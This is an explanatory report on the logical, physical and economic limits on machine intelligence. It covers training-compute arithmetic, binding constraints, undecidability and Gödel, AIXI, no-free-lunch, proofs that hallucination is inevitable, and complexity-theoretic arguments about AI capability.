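# Physical, algorithmic and computability limits on machine intelligence, and which one binds next

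## What it means for a limit to bind

Several kinds of limit apply to the computers that machine intelligence runs on. Some come from logic, because no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. Some come from physics, because signals take time to travel and erasing information gives off heat. Others depend on the economic conditions of the time, such as the number of chips that factories produce or the amount of text that people have written. Writers on AI cite all of these as reasons to expect progress to slow or stop, often together, although a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 has very little in common with a queue for grid connections. A forecast of progress has to identify which limit AI developers will reach first.

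### How computation goes into a model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters. A computer multiplies an input by these numbers and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce an output. For a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and the output is a prediction of the next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw on earlier tokens in the calculation for each token.

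Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs text through the network (the forward pass) and compares the predictions with the tokens that came next. It then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error (the backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, requires only forward passes.

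This report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count is an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote.

For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice that, because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, explains, the computer has to work out the effect of changing the parameters and also the effect of changing each layer's inputs. Two plus four makes six, which gives the standard rule:

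training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 1e12 parameters (a 1 followed by 12 zeros) and 3e13 tokens of training text. The rule gives 6 × 1e12 × 3e13 = 1.8e26 FLOP. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and then only those active parameters count, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI.)

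We can convert that number into a count of Nvidia's H100 chips. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, puts the H100 at about 1e15 FLOP per second and $30,000. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs get only 30–50% of a chip's top speed, since chips sometimes sit idle until data arrives. At 40%, the example needs about 58,000 chips for 90 days. Those chips would cost $1.7 billion, not including buildings or power lines.

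Running the same model takes 2e12 FLOP per token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, a rate that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2e16 FLOP, so nine billion such answers use as much compute as the training run. A popular product can serve that many answers. The developer trains the model once and can then copy it without training again, but every use takes more compute.

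The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), already used the rule, leaving attention out of the count. For Meta's Llama 2 models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, a fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 1.12 to 1.20 times the rule's answer, an error too small to matter for most purposes. The error grows with sequence length. By the formula in *CWM*, attention adds 6 × sequence length × layer width × number of layers to the compute for each token. For a network with the shape of the smallest Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 32 layers of width 4,096) on sequences of 131,072 tokens, attention alone would take about two and a half times the total compute the rule predicts. Reinforcement learning also adds forward passes that the rule omits, because the model must generate its attempts before anyone can score them.

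Secrecy is a bigger source of error than any of this. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, and even the estimates that Epoch AI grades as "confident" could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the lowest grade, where the margin is a factor of 31. Errors of this size hardly matter for a physical limit that is many factors of ten away, but they matter a good deal for predicting whether chips will run short next year.

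### Four meanings of "cannot"

People who say that AI cannot do something may mean that no machine could. This is a hard limit, which follows from logic or physical law and which no design can overcome. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list several hard limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. They concede that such lists rarely settle whether a concrete feat, such as simulating a whole human brain, is out of reach.

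A claimed limit may also apply to only one design. For example, a model with frozen parameters cannot store a new experience in them. A proof about one architecture can be just as rigorous as Turing's, but it applies only to that architecture, which engineers are free to change or extend with a memory or a calculator.

Other tasks are possible for a machine but cost more than anyone will pay. If the compute cost of a fixed AI workload fell fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Falling prices help much less when the cost grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each additional item on a list doubles the work, a thousandfold cut in price lets the same budget cover only about ten more items.

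Finally, something can be possible and affordable but still take a long time. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a drug trial has to last as long as the disease takes to run its course. This kind of delay is a friction, which slows progress or raises its cost without stopping it.

Arguments about limits go wrong when they switch between these meanings. The fact that no program solves the halting problem would imply that AI research will stall only if that research required solving it for every program, and human researchers have made progress without doing so. The opposite mistake is just as common. Some people conclude that there are no hard limits because several predicted ones turned out to be matters of cost. A claim about a limit in the first sense needs a theorem or a law of nature as evidence, the second needs a theorem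 plus a reason why nobody will change the design, the third needs a budget, and the fourth needs a construction schedule.

### When a constraint binds

A constraint binds when relaxing it would raise output now, while adding only other inputs would do little. Economists use the same idea to study poor growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) starts from the observation that some constraints bind more than others, so a reformer should look for the most serious one first.

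Suppose an AI laboratory has 100 researchers and enough compute for 60 experiments a week, and each result takes one experiment and a week of one researcher's time. The laboratory gets 60 results a week, and 40 researchers have nothing to test. Hiring more researchers would not add results, but compute for ten more experiments would add ten, so compute is the limit that binds. Once the laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, the number of researchers binds instead, and any additional chips would sit idle.

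All of that rests on the fixed proportion of one to one. Perhaps researchers with more time can design smaller experiments, or get more out of old data. Economists describe how readily one input takes another's place with a number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which the cheapest mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one per cent. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. A common formula, with L for researchers and E for experiments, is

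output = (½L^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

with the cases σ = 0 and σ = 1 taken as limits. Hold the laboratory at 60 experiments a week and let only the number of researchers grow:

| Researchers | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| 200 | 60 | 92 | 110 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 113 | 245 | 530 |
| No limit | 60 | 120 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

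In the σ = 0.5 column, compute limits output to 120 results no matter how many researchers the laboratory hires. This limit is easy to miss at first, because doubling the staff still raises output by 23%. At σ = 1, the word "binding" no longer applies. Ten per cent more of either input raises output by about five per cent, so the sensible question is which input costs less.

This example resembles a current dispute about AI research. If AI systems take over the researchers' work, the number of these systems could grow enormously while the number of chips for experiments does not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They found that research labor and compute were strong substitutes under one model, but that σ was near zero under another, so the data do not yet settle which column applies.

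Replacement can also work for a while and then run out. Letting a model generate more text before it answers, or sample many answers and keep the best, can make up for a smaller training run. *GATE* writes this as

capability = training compute × (running compute multiplier)^(1/m)

in which "capability" is the size of training run that would do equally well without the extra effort, and m lies between 1 and 2. With m = 2, spending a hundred times more compute on each answer does the work of a training run ten times larger. Most single techniques of this kind cover only one or two orders of magnitude, and past that range only a larger training run will do. Those figures go back to 2023, before the first reasoning models, so the range may well be wider now. It presumably still ends somewhere.

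### Limits that nobody reaches

Headroom is the ratio between a limit and the present value of the quantity it limits. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the text, images and video available by 2030 would be enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Measured from the worked example of 1.8e26 FLOP, the headroom is between 330 and about a million. The same forecast considers a latency wall, which limits the size of a run because each training step takes a minimum time. A training run is therefore subject to several limits, and only the lowest binds. If chips and power could support runs of at most 1e28 FLOP, for example, the data limit would still exist, but no run would reach it.

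The order in which limits are reached depends on growth rates as well as headroom. The time to reach a fixed limit is the logarithm of the headroom divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A thousandfold headroom lasts three years if the quantity grows tenfold a year, while a tenfold headroom lasts nearly six if it grows by half each year. Training compute is currently growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. At that rate, the range of headroom for data would last three and a half to eight and a half years, though the limit may move in the meantime.

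A limit on the world as a whole may not yet bind a single company. World production of AI chips caps the total compute available, but one company can grow faster than that total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three developers of leading models, used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Starting from a quarter of the total, taking a larger share can add at most a factor of four, on top of any growth in the total. The leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and their growth would then depend far more closely on the pace of world production.

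### Effective compute

Counting FLOP misses one way around a shortage, which is to need fewer of them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lays out the chain: money buys operations at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations yield performance at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Multiplying along the chain gives effective compute:

effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

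The last factor is relative to an older algorithm. If today's methods need a third as much compute as the older one did to reach the same performance, the example's 1.8e26 FLOP count as 5.4e26 effective FLOP.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), two OpenAI researchers, gave an early statement of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. Over those years, the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two figures gives 7.5 million. They called this part of their paper speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, because it didn't account for methods that made new capabilities possible.

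Genewein and colleagues estimate the current yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Taken at face value, these factors imply that effective compute would still rise four- or fivefold a year if spending stopped growing.

That is too generous, because the factors are not independent. Better algorithms come out of experiments, and experiments run on chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the speed of algorithmic progress as

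dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the algorithmic gain so far, E the compute that goes into research, and β and λ are positive. Divide by A to get the growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. With research compute held constant, that rate falls as A rises; if β is 1, it halves every time the algorithms get twice as good. A halt in chips would then slow the algorithms as well, after a delay. The equation assumes that experiments are the only input worth counting, which is the fixed-proportions worry in its strictest form, and someone who believes that clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments will reject it.

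A single multiplier also doesn't show how gains vary with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a gain measured at one size may not hold at another. Part of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

### Which limit, for what, and for how long

Training models, running them and doing research all use the same chips, but different shortages limit them. A training run needs data and a huge number of closely connected chips for months. Serving users needs chips near enough to answer quickly, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Research needs many smaller runs and someone to think them up. It also uses more compute than outsiders tend to assume. According to a March 2026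 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of spending on R&D compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that improve their successors, distinguishes five possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training, and data.

The question "will AI hit a limit?" is too vague to answer unless it specifies which limit developers reach first, in which of these three activities, and how long it holds them back. A power shortage that ends when a plant opens in two years would slow progress temporarily, while a training method with no gains left could hold progress flat until somebody found another.

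## Problems no program can solve

A type of yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input, no matter how fast the computer is or how much memory it has. Logicians have known examples since the 1930s, and writers on AI have often drawn much stronger conclusions from them than the theorems support.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and reports whether it will finish or run forever, for example because a loop waits for a counter to reach a number that it has already passed. The modern version of Turing's proof that nobody can write one takes four steps:

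1. Suppose that such a checker, H, exists. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes and correctly reports whether P halts on that input.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that P halts, D enters an endless loop. If H reports that P runs forever, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way.
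4. So no checker is right about every program.

The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so it also applies if H is a neural network. Random guessing doesn't help. If a randomised checker always finished and was right two times out of three, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Any checker that always answers is wrong on infinitely many cases, because a programmer could fix a finite number of mistakes with a list of corrections.

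The theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether programs halt, but many individual programs are easy to decide. For example, a program that only adds up a hundred numbers clearly halts. Programmers can also guarantee that every program halts by using a restricted language in which each loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions.

### Rice's theorem and verified software

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

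Suppose we had a perfect checker for the property "sometimes prints the password". To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, we could write a new program that silently runs P on x and then prints the password. This new program prints the password exactly when P halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or of a limited run, such as whether it stops within a million steps. It also allows proofs about particular programs. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, comes with a computer-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. They could do this because they wrote the compiler and the proof together, whereas a universal checker would have to handle every program. Practical checkers get around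 the theorem by sometimes giving no verdict or by rejecting some correct programs.

In AI safety, Rice's theorem rules out a program that correctly sorts all possible programs into safe and unsafe, but a developer might still prove that one particular system is safe. Rice's theorem isn't the reason nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936 to the form now standard: if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic, and a program can list its axioms, then there is a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

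A slightly weaker version follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove or disprove every statement of the form "program P halts on input x". A program could then search through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found a proof of the statement or of its negation. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

Gödel's theorem shows that no single set of axioms can settle all of arithmetic. Any particular truth that one system can't prove is still provable in a stronger one. Machines have still been able to prove new theorems despite this limit. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

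### Do humans escape these limits?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a mathematician's reasoning were the work of a machine, some formal system F would prove exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can establish.
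2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove a certain statement G, which is true if F is consistent.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, so the reasoning was not the work of a machine after all.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made as early as 1960, is that nobody has justified the fourth premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to describe everything the mathematician can establish. People don't know that about their own reasoning. Even Gottlob Frege, an extremely careful logician, built a system on axioms that Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to be contradictory. A defender can switch to an ideal mathematician who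 eventually corrects every mistake, but then the argument is no longer about actual people, and the defender has to explain why a machine couldn't correct its mistakes too.

If human reasoning isn't computable, the brain must do something that no computer can simulate. Penrose suggested that consciousness may depend on new, uncomputable physics. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal as a dissent from the widely accepted conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process. If Penrose were right, AI on ordinary computers would lack something that mathematicians have. Someone would still have to show that this mattered for writing software or designing drugs.

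### AIXI and the top of the scale

The halting problem also arises in the best-known mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent, AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter sets out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI starts out knowing only that a program could generate its environment.

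To choose an action, AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then finds the plan with the highest weighted average of total future reward across these programs, and takes the plan's first action. Ray Solomonoff had already devised the weighting for prediction, and Hutter added the planning.

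Shane Legg and Hutter later turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

score = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score on this average, though other agents can do better in particular environments.

No program can work out AIXI's choices in general. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that the calculation would require knowing which programs halt. A program that hasn't yet reproduced the past observations may be slow or stuck forever. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), the intelligence score is incomputable because finding the shortest program for an environment also runs into the halting problem.

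However, we can approximate the weights from below by running every program for longer and longer, and adding a program's weight to the total once its output matches the observations. The total never falls and gets as close as we like to the true value, but we can never tell how close it is.

Choosing an action is harder. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claimed that a program could also converge on AIXI's actions, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it can't. If two actions are equally good, the estimates of their value can keep changing order forever, and no finite calculation reveals the tie. Improving approximations do converge on a nearly optimal agent if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and we slightly change how we define the value of an endless future.

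Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that any computer could run in principle. It outperforms every agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per step. Its own computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is already 1.3e30. Even at one FLOP per program, that is about 7,000 times the 1.8e26 FLOP training run in the earlier example.

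Intelligence in this sense therefore has a ceiling, but nothing in the mathematics puts that ceiling near the human level. Even AIXI, the agent at the ceiling, is not omniscient, because it has to learn from experience. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, infer that the score can keep rising with more compute and the right algorithms, but they concede that brute-force methods would need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains. The score is a questionable guide to practical ability, because it averages over every computable world and we only need AI to work in this one.

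### No free lunch

Averaging over all possible worlds is even more of a problem in the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose an algorithm sees the correct labels, 0 or 1, for some inputs and predicts the rest. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every algorithm has the same error rate on the inputs it hasn't seen. Some critics of AI take this to mean that no learning algorithm can be generally good.

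Four inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, can be labelled in 16 ways. Once an algorithm has seen the labels of three inputs, two possible labellings remain, which differ only in the fourth label. Any prediction of that label is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. This holds whatever the first three labels are, so no algorithm does better than a coin flip on average across the 16 labellings.

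But almost all of these labellings are noise. With 1,000 inputs there are 2^1000 labellings, but fewer than 2^900 programs are shorter than 900 bits, so at most about one labelling in 1e30 has a description more than 10% shorter than a plain list of its labels. The theorem gives each patternless labelling the same weight as each one with a pattern, while Solomonoff's weighting favours the simple ones.

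The problems that people care about are not a random draw from all possible labellings. Grigoryan (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* that a general AI only has to do well on the problems that agents actually face. The no-free-lunch theorem still shows that no algorithm can learn without built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely, but this also applies to human brains, which evidently can learn.

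### Must language models make mistakes?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses Turing's trick to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. The paper defines hallucination much more broadly than everyday usage does. It assumes a function f that gives the only correct output for each input, and counts a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

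The proof lists all the models at every stage of training as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2 and so on. It then defines f so that f(s0) differs from h0's output on s0, f(s1) differs from the outputs of both h0 and h1 on s1, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on every input from its own position in the list onward, which is infinitely many inputs. A program can compute f, because for each input it only has to run the models up to that position and return something none of them returned. The list can include all existing language models.

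The proof is valid, but f is defined only to contradict the models. If s7 asks for the capital of France and h7 outputs "Paris", the "correct" answer under f is something other than Paris. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that the argument needs a ground truth defined outside the list of models. Nobody has shown that the facts people ask about behave like f. Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem doesn't cover models that get information about f from elsewhere, such as a database.

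A model can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Xu and colleagues had already agreed that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argued that one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong for some choice of f. The same is true of the calculator if we allow an f on which 3 + 8 is 12. The disagreement is about whether such an f should count, and it shouldn't if the question is how reliable AI can become. However, a system that often outputs "I don't know" may not be much use.

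Even if we accept the strange choice of f, being wrong on infinitely many inputs may hardly matter. Suppose users ask question number n with probability 2^(−n), and a model is wrong on every question after the twentieth. It is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good training data can make the probability of error as low as we like, whatever f is. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training data, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. That makes the method impractical for building a better chatbot, but the result shows that we can't blame the errors of actual models on Turing's trick.

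Kalai and colleagues have a more ordinary explanation. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing was always the better strategy. They propose announcing a penalty in the instructions, such as nine points off for a wrong answer against one point for a right one, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. In their account, the errors persist because of a scoring rule that developers can change, not because of a theorem.

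### Undecidability in AI development

No known bottleneck in AI development is caused by undecidability, although a few come close. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, the grader can't determine in general whether a model's program will ever finish or is correct for every input. Developers therefore set a time limit and run a batch of tests. These checks sometimes give a program the wrong grade, but training doesn't need perfect grades.

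Self-improving AI is a more serious candidate. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Incompleteness limits which improvements it can find, because some helpful changes may have no proof. AI companies don't require a proof; they make a change, train a model and measure the result. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation a more plausible practical barrier, since self-improvement could stall if the supply of good feedback doesn't keep up with the systems that need it. Good feedback may well become scarce and expensive, but undecidability would not be the cause.

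The theorems also assume unlimited memory, or inputs of unlimited size. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states. If it gets no new input and hasn't stopped after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. In principle, then, we could settle the halting question for any real computer by waiting long enough. With 300 bits of memory, the wait could be 2e90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Given enough time, we could also find out whether a conjecture has a proof of under a million symbols by trying every candidate.

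## Problems that take too long to solve

A computer can settle any finite question by trying every candidate answer, but for many useful questions this would take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theory is the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Some critics have used it to argue that AI can't become much more capable than people, and others to argue that nobody can train a human-level AI from data. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that an AI model had refuted one of the field's main conjectures.

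### P, NP and 3-SAT

Theorists call a method fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of whether a round trip through a list of cities can stay within a distance limit. A tour within the limit proves that the answer is yes, since anyone can add up its distances. Failing to find one after a long search doesn't prove that the answer is no, because a short enough tour may still exist.

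Every problem in P is also in NP, because one way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. Nobody has published an accepted proof that the two classes are the same or that they differ. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check.

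The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Here is an instance with four variables:

1. a or b or c
2. not-a or b or d
3. not-b or c or d
4. not-b or not-c or d
5. not-a or not-c or not-d

Guessing and following the consequences is quicker than trying all 16 settings. Suppose a is true and d is false. Clause 2 then holds only if b is true. But then clause 3 requires c to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so the guess fails. Therefore, whenever a is true, d must be true. If we set both to true, clause 5 requires c to be false, and then all five clauses hold whatever b is. Checking that solution takes a few seconds, but with n variables there are 2^n settings to search.

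A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the first examples in the early 1970s. Their proofs rely on the fact that checking an answer is a computation. A program can quickly write out the steps of that computation as a logical formula in which the bits of the unknown answer are variables. The formula has a solution exactly when some answer passes the check, so a fast method for 3-SAT would solve every problem in NP quickly.

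A computer that tries 1e15 settings a second would take 40 million years to try all the settings of 100 variables. The best older method for 3-SAT has a proven worst-case time of about 1.307^n steps for n variables. At 1e15 steps a second, that is less than a millisecond for 100 variables but more than two trillion years for 300.

### Why solvers succeed anyway

Engineers who check chip designs nevertheless solve formulas with more than a million variables. The trillion-year figure is a worst-case bound, and most formulas are much easier. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque generated random 3-SAT formulas in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992). Formulas with few clauses per variable were easy because they had many solutions, and those with many were easy because contradictions showed up early. The hard ones clustered around 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half the formulas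 have a solution.

Modern solvers rely on the trick from the worked example. When a guess fails, the solver adds the reason as a new clause, "not-a or d" in that example, and never repeats that mistake. A new clause with two variables rules out a quarter of all settings, however many variables the formula has. Industrial formulas also tend to have a few variables that determine most of the others. In *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) found a logistics formula with 6,783 variables in which setting 12 of them correctly let simple deduction settle the rest. Twelve variables have only 4,096 settings, but a solver must first find the right 12.

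These solvers are not guaranteed to finish quickly. One example is a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken showed in 1985 that the style of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to prove it. Cryptographers look for problems whose typical instances are hard, so a solver that can verify a whole processor still can't recover the key of a modern cipher.

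Accepting a slightly worse answer helps too. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. The possible saving was then less than a hundredth of one per cent, which would have been too small to matter to a delivery company. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took the researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one processor, according to Eurasia Review.

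Some problems are hard even to approximate well in the worst case. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight ways to set them, so a random setting satisfies seven-eighths of a formula's clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

### The argument that complexity caps AI

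Some writers expect AI to be held back by the same exponential growth that holds back people. The technologist Ramez Naam made a version of this argument in 2014 about AI systems that design their own successors. In a general form, it has five steps:

1. Planning, design, scheduling and theorem proving involve NP-hard problems.
2. The time needed to solve an NP-hard problem grows exponentially with its size.
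3. A vast increase in computing power therefore lets an AI solve only slightly larger problems.
4. What an agent can achieve in the world depends on the size of the problems it can solve.
5. AI will therefore achieve only slightly more than people do.

Step 3 is right for some real tasks. For example, if an attacker can break a cipher only by guessing the key, a millionfold speed-up lets them break a key just 20 bits longer in the same time.

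In *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued against this view. Much of his objection is that exponential growth applies to worst cases and exact answers, while a real-world agent faces particular problems and can usually accept an approximation. The Swedish tour and the chip formulas both support him on this point.

He also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two methods that take n² microseconds and n² hours are in the same class. An AI whose solving time grew at the same rate as a human expert's, but which was a thousand times faster, would finish a year of the expert's work in about nine hours. Both better hardware and better algorithms can produce gains of this kind. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers, cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve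 in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

An agent can also choose a different problem. A company that can't find the optimal delivery routes can open another depot, and a thief who can't break a bank's encryption can trick an employee into revealing a password. The theorems apply to a fixed problem, but people and companies usually want a result they can reach in several ways.

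Gwern's remaining objection is to step 4, because a small advantage can have a large payoff. Suppose one trader wins 52% of independent, equally large bets against another. The better trader comes out ahead about 90% of the time over 1,001 bets, and almost always over 10,001. In many competitions, whoever is slightly better or earlier wins nearly everything. An AI might also run as thousands of copies, each keeping what it gains.

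Any one of these replies is enough to refute the argument that NP-hardness caps AI. They show only that NP-hardness is a poor reason to expect AI to be weak, not that AI will be powerful. The argument would also imply that humans can't be much more powerful than chimpanzees, since neither can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, but humans have changed the world far more than chimpanzees have.

### The claimed proof that human-level intelligence can't be learned

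A different argument concerns the training of AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" that only look like human minds. Their proof imagines an engineer under generous conditions, who may use any learning method and draw examples of human behaviour at will. Its main steps are:

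1. The engineer can sample pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it.
2. She succeeds if she finds a program of limited length that behaves like a person in new situations noticeably more often than random choice would.
3. If some method always achieved this in a feasible time, it would also solve a known problem about labelled examples, in which the task is to tell whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does much better than chance.
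4. By a 2022 result of Shuichi Hirahara, a fast method for that problem would give fast randomised methods for everything in NP.
5. Almost nobody believes such methods exist, so the engineer's task is intractable.

Step 2 requires only that an AI imitate people slightly better than chance, so the claim is very strong. If the proof worked, AI developers couldn't count on meeting even that requirement.

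Michael Guerzhoy objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that step 3 depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Step 3 takes the labelled examples from Hirahara's problem and treats them as human behaviour. Hirahara needed examples whose pattern is extremely hard to find, and nobody has shown that the pattern in human behaviour is that hard to find. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, but a developer only needs a method that works for data from people. In the same way, a chip designer needs to solve the formula for a particular chip, not the worst 3-SAT formula.

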